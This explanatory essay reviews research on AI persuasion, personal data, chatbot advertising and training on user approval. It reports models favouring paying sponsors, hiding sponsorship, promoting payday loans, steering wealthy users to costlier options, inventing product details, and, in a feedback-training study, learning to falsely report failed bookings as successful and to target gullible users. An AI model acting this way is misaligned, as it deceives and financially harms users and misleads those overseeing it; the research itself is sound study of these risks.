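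The best-known evidence from conversations is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

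People's odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with humans, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

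It is unclear whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, though the original paper concluded that they did. When one result is significant and another is not, the difference between them may still be due to chance, so GPT-4 with the facts has to be compared directly with GPT-4 without them. In September 2026, the researchers published an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) because they had miscalculated this comparison. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6% (p = 0.07). The 150 debates on each side of the comparison are too few to tell a large benefit from none.

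A far larger study found a tiny benefit from using information about the person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conversations, the model's instructions included the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In others, the researchers used this information, plus nine demographic and political facts, to train either the model itself or a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies.

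| | Debates | Political conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Personal data | Six demographic facts | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine demographic and political facts |
| Outcome | Agreement with the opponent, from 1 to 5 | Agreement with a political statement, from 0 to 100 |
| Effect of AI without the data | 21.9% higher odds than a human opponent (not significant) | 8.5 points compared with no persuasion |
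| Further effect of the data | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

Personal data therefore added only about a twentieth to the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation. The three methods gave similar results, and none added more than one point. The two studies are compatible because the interval from the debates is wide enough to include a very small effect. They also measured different things, since people in the debates had to argue for a side researchers had randomly assigned, whereas those in the political conversations discussed their own opinions.

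The effect may be small partly because a chatbot without a profile still learns about the person as they talk. The political conversations lasted seven turns on average, and someone who explains why she opposes a policy tells the model more about how to persuade her than her age would. These experiments measure only what data collected in advance adds to what the chatbot learns in conversation, so they do not show that a chatbot would do as well if it ignored what the person said.

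Smaller studies from 2026 have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A chatbot whose guesses about users were as poor as some of those in Zaman and Garimella's study might therefore do better with generic messages.

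*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) had 407 people consider an unfamiliar, fictional situation in which an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. People were more likely to follow the assistant than the expert, even when it did not tailor its arguments to them. Neither tailoring nor a warmer tone increased trust in a way that made the assistant more persuasive. People seeking shopping or financial advice often start out knowing little too, so they may defer to an assistant whether or not it knows them.

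A chatbot can also adapt its style instead of its arguments. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality made people like it more but did not make it more persuasive. Being liked may still benefit a provider in other ways. Providers of companion apps, for example, have an obvious interest in users seeing the app as a friend. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalisation made people more likely to see an AI system as a friend than as a tool, though it did not make the system more enjoyable to use.

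On balance, there is little evidence that a stored profile makes an argument much more convincing. But in all these experiments the researchers decided in advance what the AI would argue for. A shopping assistant can also use personal data to decide which product to promote, when, and at what price. The pricing models show how valuable such data can be to a seller even if the sales pitch is the same for everyone. In the book experiment, the sponsored titles were chosen at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect a real advertiser could do better by matching titles to each reader.

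### Why a long list of facts persuades people

In political persuasion, information about the subject seems to help a chatbot much more than information about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasive strategies, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. That 2.3-point gain is about five times the gain from personal data.

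With this strategy, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with the other strategies. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, so a person would have had to check almost three claims a minute to keep up.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A chatbot that aims to convince people will apparently use weak evidence as readily as strong evidence, and the listener can't easily tell which is which. This information asymmetry is about the world rather than the user, so deleting the user's data would not reduce it.

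Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained.

These participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, so persuasion may be much harder in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that result from a field experiment. Persuasion about politics may also be a poor guide to persuasion about purchases. People have often held their political opinions for years and hear opposing arguments from many sources, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar books or funds may hear only from the assistant. The successful book recommendations also used less analytical language than the descriptions of other books, which suggests that a long list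 of facts is not the only way to persuade.

### Persuasion that helps the person persuaded

The same abilities can correct a false belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system that tailored its arguments to them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that their belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The figure covers the whole conversation, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the tailoring. But it is a large change in beliefs people often hold stubbornly, and someone who gives up a false theory for good reasons is better informed.

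A persuasive conversation of this kind is not necessarily manipulation if the evidence is sound. But a chatbot that promoted a false theory with the same tailoring and as many claims might seem just as reasonable to the person talking to it.

In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people's choices depended heavily on the assistant's goal. The neutral and manipulative assistants used the same model and had the same personality data about each user. They differed only in their instructions, which users could not see. After talking to the neutral assistant, 48% of people preferred the best financial option, compared with 15% after talking to a manipulative one. For emotional decisions, the shares were 66% and 37%.

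## Do AI assistants put a paying sponsor before the user?

Researchers wrote the hidden instructions in those experiments, but a provider that earns money from advertisers has a reason to write similar ones. Several of the largest providers now sell advertising. The effect on users depends a lot on whether the ads appear beside the assistant's answer or change the answer itself.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

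OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Logged-in adults on the Free and cheap Go plans may see ads, while the more expensive plans have none (OpenAI, 2026). The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private. OpenAI later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

OpenAI's ads appear below the answer with a label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 comparison of the major providers' ad systems, reports that OpenAI selects ads through an auction that weighs advertisers' bids and each ad's relevance to the context and apparent intent of the conversation. A user's messages therefore help determine which ads she sees, but advertisers can't read them. Search Engine Journal reports that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and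 clicks. OpenAI also says it shows no ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to accounts it identifies as under 18. Free users can turn off ads, but they then get fewer messages a day.

Other providers have made different choices. The table draws on the same comparison and on *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), which cites the companies' own documentation.

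| Service | Where users see ads | How conversations affect ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Context and intent help select the ad |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search results) | Above, below and, in some countries, inside the summary | The search query and the generated summary help select the ad |
| Microsoft Copilot | In Copilot's search and answers | Signals from the conversation help select the ad |
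| Meta AI | Meta has not disclosed any paid placement in chats | Meta uses AI chats to personalise ads across its apps |
| Claude | Nowhere | Anthropic promises no ads, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placements |

According to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security), Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carries ads. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app.

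An outside audit supports part of OpenAI's promise. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how Emma Lurie and colleagues ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads, which were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads, though the audit can't explain why. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for $10,000.

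It also can't show that the answers themselves are independent. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't check whether a company has subtly tuned its model to favour a product. Researchers could compare answers on plans with and without ads, but this would miss any tuning that affected both.

### How an auction can place ads inside an answer

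In some proposed systems, advertisers bid while the model is writing, and the winner influences the next words. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a clearer separation between ads and answers. The model first writes its answer without ads, and the platform then inserts labelled, pre-screened ads between the sentences or paragraphs.

Advertisers bid on broad "genres", such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the conversation. For each possible ad position, the platform estimates how likely the reader is to be interested in each genre. It multiplies the bids by these likelihoods and picks the ads and positions with the highest total value.

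Suppose an answer about a holiday has a paragraph on flights, another on hotels, and room for one ad. An airline bids $1.00 and a hotel chain bids $0.80, each in its own genre. The platform estimates a 70% chance that the reader is interested in airlines after the flights paragraph, and a 90% chance that she is interested in hotels after the hotels paragraph. Each ad would fit much less well after the other paragraph. The airline's best position is worth $0.70 and the hotel chain's is worth $0.72, so the hotel chain wins.

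The hotel chain pays $0.70, which is the value the airline loses by not being shown. This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where each winner pays for the loss its ad causes the other advertisers. The hotel chain can't gain by misstating its value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. With real ads this holds only approximately, because a genre such as "airlines" covers both business travellers and families on a budget.

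Xu and colleagues say that the auction approximately maximises social welfare, but they define social welfare as the combined gain of the advertisers and the platform, excluding the user's. The user benefits from the labels, the screening and an unaltered answer, and she probably prefers relevant ads to irrelevant ones. But the auction has to place a fixed number of ads, even if all of them would be bad for her.

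The highest bidder may be the seller whose offer benefits the user least. In the earlier hotel example, a hotel that sells the better room for $190 gains $70, while one that sells it for $130 gains $10. If travellers were equally likely to book at either price, the $190 hotel could bid seven times as much for the ad, although the traveller would be $60 better off at the $130 hotel. A platform could add an estimate of the user's gain to each ad's score, but it would then sometimes have to turn down the highest bidder.

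### What models do when they know who the sponsors are

A provider could also tell the model who the sponsors are and let it write the recommendation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models handle the resulting conflict of interest. They used the norms of cooperative conversation and American advertising rules to identify seven situations in which a model could favour the company over the user.

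| Situation | Choice that favours the company | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two equivalent products | Recommend the more expensive, sponsored one | Over half the time for 18 of 23 models |
| User asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bring up a sponsored alternative | Sometimes for every model, and always for Grok 4.1 Fast |
| User is comparing two products | Lie about the sponsored one or praise it more | No factual lies, but extra praise ranged from almost never (Claude 4.5 Opus) to about 95% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
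| User might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Hide the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| Sponsored product has a drawback | Hide the drawback (in this test, a high price) | 21% on average |
| Model can do the task itself | Promote a sponsored service as well | From 0% (three of ten models) to 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Sponsored service is harmful | Recommend it | At least 60% for nine of ten models, and 0–1% for Claude 4.5 Opus |

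The figures for praise, hidden sponsorship and hidden prices cover only conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored product.

In the main experiment, each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its instructions named a few randomly chosen airlines that paid the site a commission, and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the experiment, a user wants to fly to Mumbai and the model knows of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one costs $1,200 to $1,500, and the other costs $500 to $700. A user who takes the sponsored flight therefore pays at least $500 more for no added benefit.

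Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. The providers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The models' job didn't require them to push the sponsoring airlines, because the user asked for a recommendation and the models had permission to give an honest one. A human agent at the same booking site might well push the same airlines, but the large differences between models suggest that developers can influence this behaviour. These results apply more directly to a travel site or shop that builds its own assistant and gives it a list of partners than to ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT's ads bias its answers, because OpenAI says it keeps the two separate.

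### Richer users are more likely to get the expensive flight

Wu and colleagues also varied what users revealed about their jobs and circumstances. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting models reason before answering raised the rate for richer users by about 18 points. It lowered the rate for poorer users by about 9 points, but that change was not statistically significant.

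To find out what was driving the recommendations, the researchers told the models the user's exact wealth and the site's commission rate. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*p* − *s*)/*w* + γ × *r* × *s*

In this equation, *s* is the price of the sponsored flight, *p* is the price of the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A high β means that the extra cost to the user, relative to her wealth, strongly affects the model's choice, and a high γ means that the site's commission does. The constant α measures any general tendency to favour the sponsor. Most models responded to the user's cost, but few responded consistently to the commission.

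Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. The model seems to have followed the hint about sponsors unless the user looked too poor to pay, rather than maximising the site's income.

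That gives poor users only partial protection. When users could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. The pattern also changed when users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. With reasoning switched on, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored alternative to 53% of poorer users and 31% of richer ones. For richer users, the main result resembles personalised pricing, since they are more likely to pay double for much the same trip.

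### Hidden sponsorship and payday loans

A model can treat users well in one respect and badly in another. Claude 4.5 Opus rarely pushed the expensive flight and never hid its price, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time when it brought up a sponsored alternative. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 89%.

These percentages depend on what counts as disclosure. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies. Maier and colleagues gave 1,000 replies from their own experiment to several judges. GPT-4o flagged hidden sponsorship in 33% of them, while another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged it in only 5%. The exact rate is uncertain, but even 5% would matter on a site with millions of users.

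The most worrying results involve payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues tested how ten models advised a user in financial trouble when instructed to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could have followed these instructions fully without ever mentioning a lender, but only Claude 4.5 Opus almost always avoided mentioning one.

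In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models that anyone can download did so in 958 of 1,000. The true rate is probably somewhat lower but still high, because the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if it warned against payday loans. They read 30 replies and concluded that such errors were rare, but 30 is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

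### Can users protect themselves by asking for a comparison?

Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could get better recommendations by adding a short instruction to their flight request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| User's added instruction | Ten downloadable models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
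| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last instruction nearly eliminated the effect. With the table, the downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% to 2% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 47% to 71% without any added instruction. This result is also more reliable than the starting rates, which varied more between judges.

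However, the table may not be the main reason the instruction worked. The instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. The researchers did not test a request for a table alone. Picking the cheapest option suits two similar flights, but would often be wrong when quality differs. The traveller in the hotel example gains $40 from the better room at $160 and only $20 from the old room at $130, so an assistant that picked the cheapest room would cost her $20.

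The model was also given both flights. An assistant that searches for flights itself could leave out the cheaper one, and users could not tell from a table of the rest. Users also have to think of asking. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) provides some evidence that they might. In its experiment with ads placed within chatbot answers, many more participants tried to ask about the ads or remove them through the chat than clicked on the disclosure link.

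Maier and colleagues argue that comparing options can't protect the payday-loan user, who is in distress and can't shop around. This is plausible, but they tested the added instructions only on flights. A table of the total cost of each way to borrow might help some people, but they would still need to know that the first suggestion was suspect. The researchers therefore conclude that the model itself must refuse to promote such loans.

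Providers can't count on a simple instruction to stop models from favoring sponsors. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. A similar instruction improved most models in the original study, but it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often at rates above 90%.

An assistant can also pass on ads without recognising them. AI agents often use outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and the tool's operator may earn a commission on the results. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer tools to agents and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. But just 9.3% of the ads collected had an explicit sponsorship label, and without one, an assistant may not know there is a sponsor to tell its user about.

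### What chatbot sites pass on to trackers

Advertising companies can also learn about users without placing an ad in the chat. Many websites contain *trackers*, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They found that 21 of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' exact words.

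Trackers' collection of what users tell chatbots appears to be mostly an accident of web design. Trackers routinely read page titles, which on a shopping site might name a type of shoe. Chatbot sites usually give each conversation its own page and title it with a summary of what the user asked. When the user opens an old conversation, the tracker records a page view and sends off the title. You.com put the user's question in the page's web address, where any tracker could read it. Microsoft's Clarity tool, which records how people use a site, captured the text that users typed on some platforms.

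Nineteen of the 21 platforms also sent the user's email address to trackers, sometimes in scrambled form. On 15 of them, a single company received both the email address and something from the conversation, which could let it connect the two. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same message to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some health chatbots passed on users' descriptions of their anxiety.

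A study found that trackers on ChatGPT's site sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, even though OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. These trackers were removed from ChatGPT and Grok before the study was published. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, since a tracking company that receives a title doesn't necessarily show it to advertisers.

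The researchers tested from one location in the United States and accepted all tracking, so users elsewhere or with stricter settings may be better protected. But Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found similar problems in a second study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. They examined nine leading services and found that six of their websites disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. Anyone with the link could open some of these conversations, so a tracker could have read them in full.

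Neither study shows what the recipients did with the data. Still, a conversation about a holiday budget could help a seller estimate what someone would pay, and a provider that keeps ads out of its answers may be sharing that information.

### The case for ads

Advertising can pay for people to use an assistant they would not otherwise buy. Ji and colleagues model a monopolist that sells plans of different quality. With subscriptions alone, the firm may offer nothing useful to the people who would pay least, because a good cheap plan would tempt its premium customers to switch. Advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve those people, and some of them benefit.

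Others lose, including some who never see an ad. In the model, the platform makes its middle plans worse than without advertising. This gives premium customers a less attractive alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than no limit or a ban. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, while a ban removes the ad revenue that helps fund them. The model leaves out competition between platforms, which could change these results.

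The benefit also depends on what free users would have had without ads. ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it carried ads, so ads did not create free access, though they may help OpenAI keep or improve it. Ji and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. Xu and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, which makes the ad revenue about $1 per user per year. Revenue per user who sees ads must be higher, since OpenAI shows them only on some plans and in some countries.

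A user who sees a labelled ad below an independent answer mainly gives her attention in exchange for the service. If the ad money changed the answer, a single recommendation like those in the flight experiment could cost her $500, more than five years of the $8-a-month Go plan.

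## Do AI assistants use what they know against users without being told to?

In the flight-booking tests, the model's instructions named the airlines that paid the site. *Et Tu, Brute?* tests assistants that have no sponsor and no instruction to sell anything but can see personal data about the user. Wealthy users still got more expensive recommendations than poor users who asked for the same thing.

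The researchers ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. In each trial, an assistant searched a catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. The catalogues covered flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans, and doctoral programmes in computer science. The study tested steering rather than personalised pricing, because prices were the same for everyone and the assistant could affect what a user paid only through the options it showed.

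The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five traits: wealthy or poor, senior or junior job, chronic illness or none, stable or disrupted life, and rich or poor neighbourhood. Their requests, such as "Find me a flight", gave no hint of their income. The assistant could look up these traits, but the task didn't require it.

The table shows how much more the recommended options cost, on average, for wealthy users than for poor ones.

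| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | No reliable figure |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. (Gemini 2.5 Flash has no figure for doctoral programmes because it too often made up catalogue entries.)

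Personal data mostly pushed prices up. Assistants that had it recommended flights that cost, on average, $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones than the flights recommended by an assistant that knew nothing about the user. For insurance, wealthy users' premiums rose by $172 a month, while poor users' fell by only $14.

An assistant can know about a user's finances without acting on that information. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but its flight recommendations hardly differed between rich and poor users. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of trials, and its recommendations differed by $138 between the two groups.

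### Working out wealth from emails

In another version, the assistant had no profile of the user and could only read the user's inbox of ten emails. Wealthy and poor users had emails with the same subject lines but different contents. In "Your Annual Tax Filing", the wealthy user had capital gains of $847,000 and the poor user had wages of $31,400. In "Life Update", the wealthy user was buying a second property and the poor user was getting help to avoid eviction.

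When the assistants could read the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile, at $59 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they could open only two emails, the gaps rose to $248 and $175. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of these trials, so it had read almost nothing except the user's finances. Wealth probably had less influence when the assistants could read more emails. A privacy setting that limits how much an assistant reads could make the steering worse if the assistant chooses what to read.

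These emails gave much clearer clues than most people's messages do. In Zaman and Garimella's study of real chat histories, income was one of the harder things to infer. But a real inbox may hold thousands of emails, and an assistant with a long memory could collect clues over months.

### Do richer people just want better seats?

The assistants may have been guessing what users wanted rather than exploiting them. A wealthy user may prefer a direct flight in a better cabin, and a poorer one may need a fully funded doctoral programme. The recommendations did differ in these ways, so wealthy users were usually getting something for the extra money. This explanation is less convincing for insurance, because the assistants offered wealthy users plans that left them less to pay for treatment, even though people with large savings can more easily cover those costs themselves.

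The users were invented, so nobody could ask them whether they wanted the better seat. But when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

This rules out the innocent explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The wealthy user had asked for the cheapest flight, and the poor user's results show that the model could find flights for less than $336. The figures are averages of five recommendations, so the wealthy user might still have had a cheap flight on her list. However, models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price, and they usually didn't point out that cheaper flights existed.

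The other two models did much better on this test. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap overall, but that figure averages four kinds of request: the cheapest flight, the most comfortable one, one under $200, and one with no stated preference. Its gap nearly vanished when users asked for the cheapest flight, so most of its steering must have happened when the request left more room for judgement. In those cases it may have guessed correctly what users wanted.

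An assistant's guess about a user can be objectionable even when it is correct. The researchers argue that an assistant breaks the norms under which a person shared her data if it reads an email about her retirement savings and uses it to choose her flight. She probably didn't expect her financial information to affect her plane ticket, even if she connected her inbox so that the assistant would know her better. She also can't object if she doesn't know that it did.

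Poor users can also end up worse off. When users asked for the most comfortable flight, the assistants still recommended cheaper flights to poor users than to wealthy users. An assistant might have shown worse seats to a poor user who had saved up for one comfortable trip because it had information about her finances.

Setting a price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap came close to zero for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that models interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone of the user's means, whereas a price limit leaves less to interpret. However, users still have to know what limit is reasonable, which they may have wanted the assistant to find out.

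### Does hiding the data help?

When the researchers blocked access to the user's finances, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. The study's design guaranteed this drop. Wealth was unrelated to job, health or neighbourhood across the 32 invented users, so the assistant had no other way to tell the wealthy users from the poor ones. In real life, a senior job and an expensive neighbourhood are good clues to wealth, so an assistant could probably still steer people who hid their bank balance.

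Hiding other facts while leaving the finances visible tended to widen the gaps. Hiding the user's job widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models and raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. As with the two emails, the models seem to have relied more on wealth when they had less other information.

The study has other limits. Each user made a single request, nobody bought anything, and everyone was either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably exaggerates the gaps. It also doesn't show why the models behave this way. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to give the expensive options to the same users (correlations of 0.74 to 0.95), although different companies trained them. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps similar training text, more than a decision by any one company to sell expensive flights.

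### Learning to please the users who are easiest to please

Training can also create harmful behaviour. Companies adjust chatbots to produce more of whatever scores well, and one convenient score is the user's reaction. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* lists signals such as whether the user clicked thumbs up, kept talking, or came back the next day. These cost almost nothing to collect, while finding out whether the advice was any good is slow and expensive. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on immediate ratings, and the chatbots misled customers as a result.

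If the model also knows something about each user, it can learn to treat users differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and two approve only of flattery. A model pleases 98 of them if it is honest with everyone, two if it flatters everyone, and all 100 if it can tell the groups apart and flatters only those two. Training on approval therefore rewards the model for identifying the users who respond to flattery, even if no one at the company intends this.

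*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that AI assistants can use what they know against users without being told to. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, about temptations such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but a few gave one when the model encouraged them to give in.

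Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background information that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Results were similar when the background did not say this directly, so the model could use other clues.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model disclosed it, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. Every user was vulnerable, because the model's advantage came from information about its own actions rather than from the user's personality.

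Mixing in standard safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying about bookings. This also let it avoid reporting a failure and was harder for the second model to detect.

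Ordinary safety tests also missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behavior. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

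No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble. They also acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can do, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

A milder case occurred in a commercial product in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT much more flattering. According to LawZero, the updated model warmly approved reckless plans, reportedly because training had put too much weight on what users liked in the moment. Complaints came quickly because the update flattered users in general. If it had flattered only one user in 50, the other 49 would have had nothing to complain about, and the flattered user might have liked it.

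### Training for sales and votes

A business may care more about sales than about thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch. The table covers a second version, in which they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

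The middle column shows how far above 50% the trained model scored when its messages competed with the original model's. The last column shows how often another model, GPT-4o, judged the messages misleading.

| Task and model | Gain in share of choices | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% |
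| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% |

False statements became more common in five of these six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, but the trained model described it as silicone, with no basis in the product description. A customer who reads only the pitch cannot tell that this detail is made up.

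The evidence for sales is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise is in Llama's rate of misleading pitches, which went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more among roughly 1,000 test products. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but hardly sold any better. So Llama seems to have increased its sales mostly by means other than false claims, and it is not clear that false claims helped either model.

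The social media results are more striking but mixed. Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled as its posts became more popular, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training for an audience's approval does not always make a model less honest, but it does not reward honesty when a false claim would win more approval.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). What the model learned from simulated customers therefore worked on humans too. The test didn't measure whether buyers ended up with worse products.

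### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Many of their makers earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what these apps do when someone tries to leave. In the study's conversation records, between 11% and 23% of chats included an explicit goodbye, and the share was higher in long chats. The app can use a goodbye as a sign that the user is about to leave.

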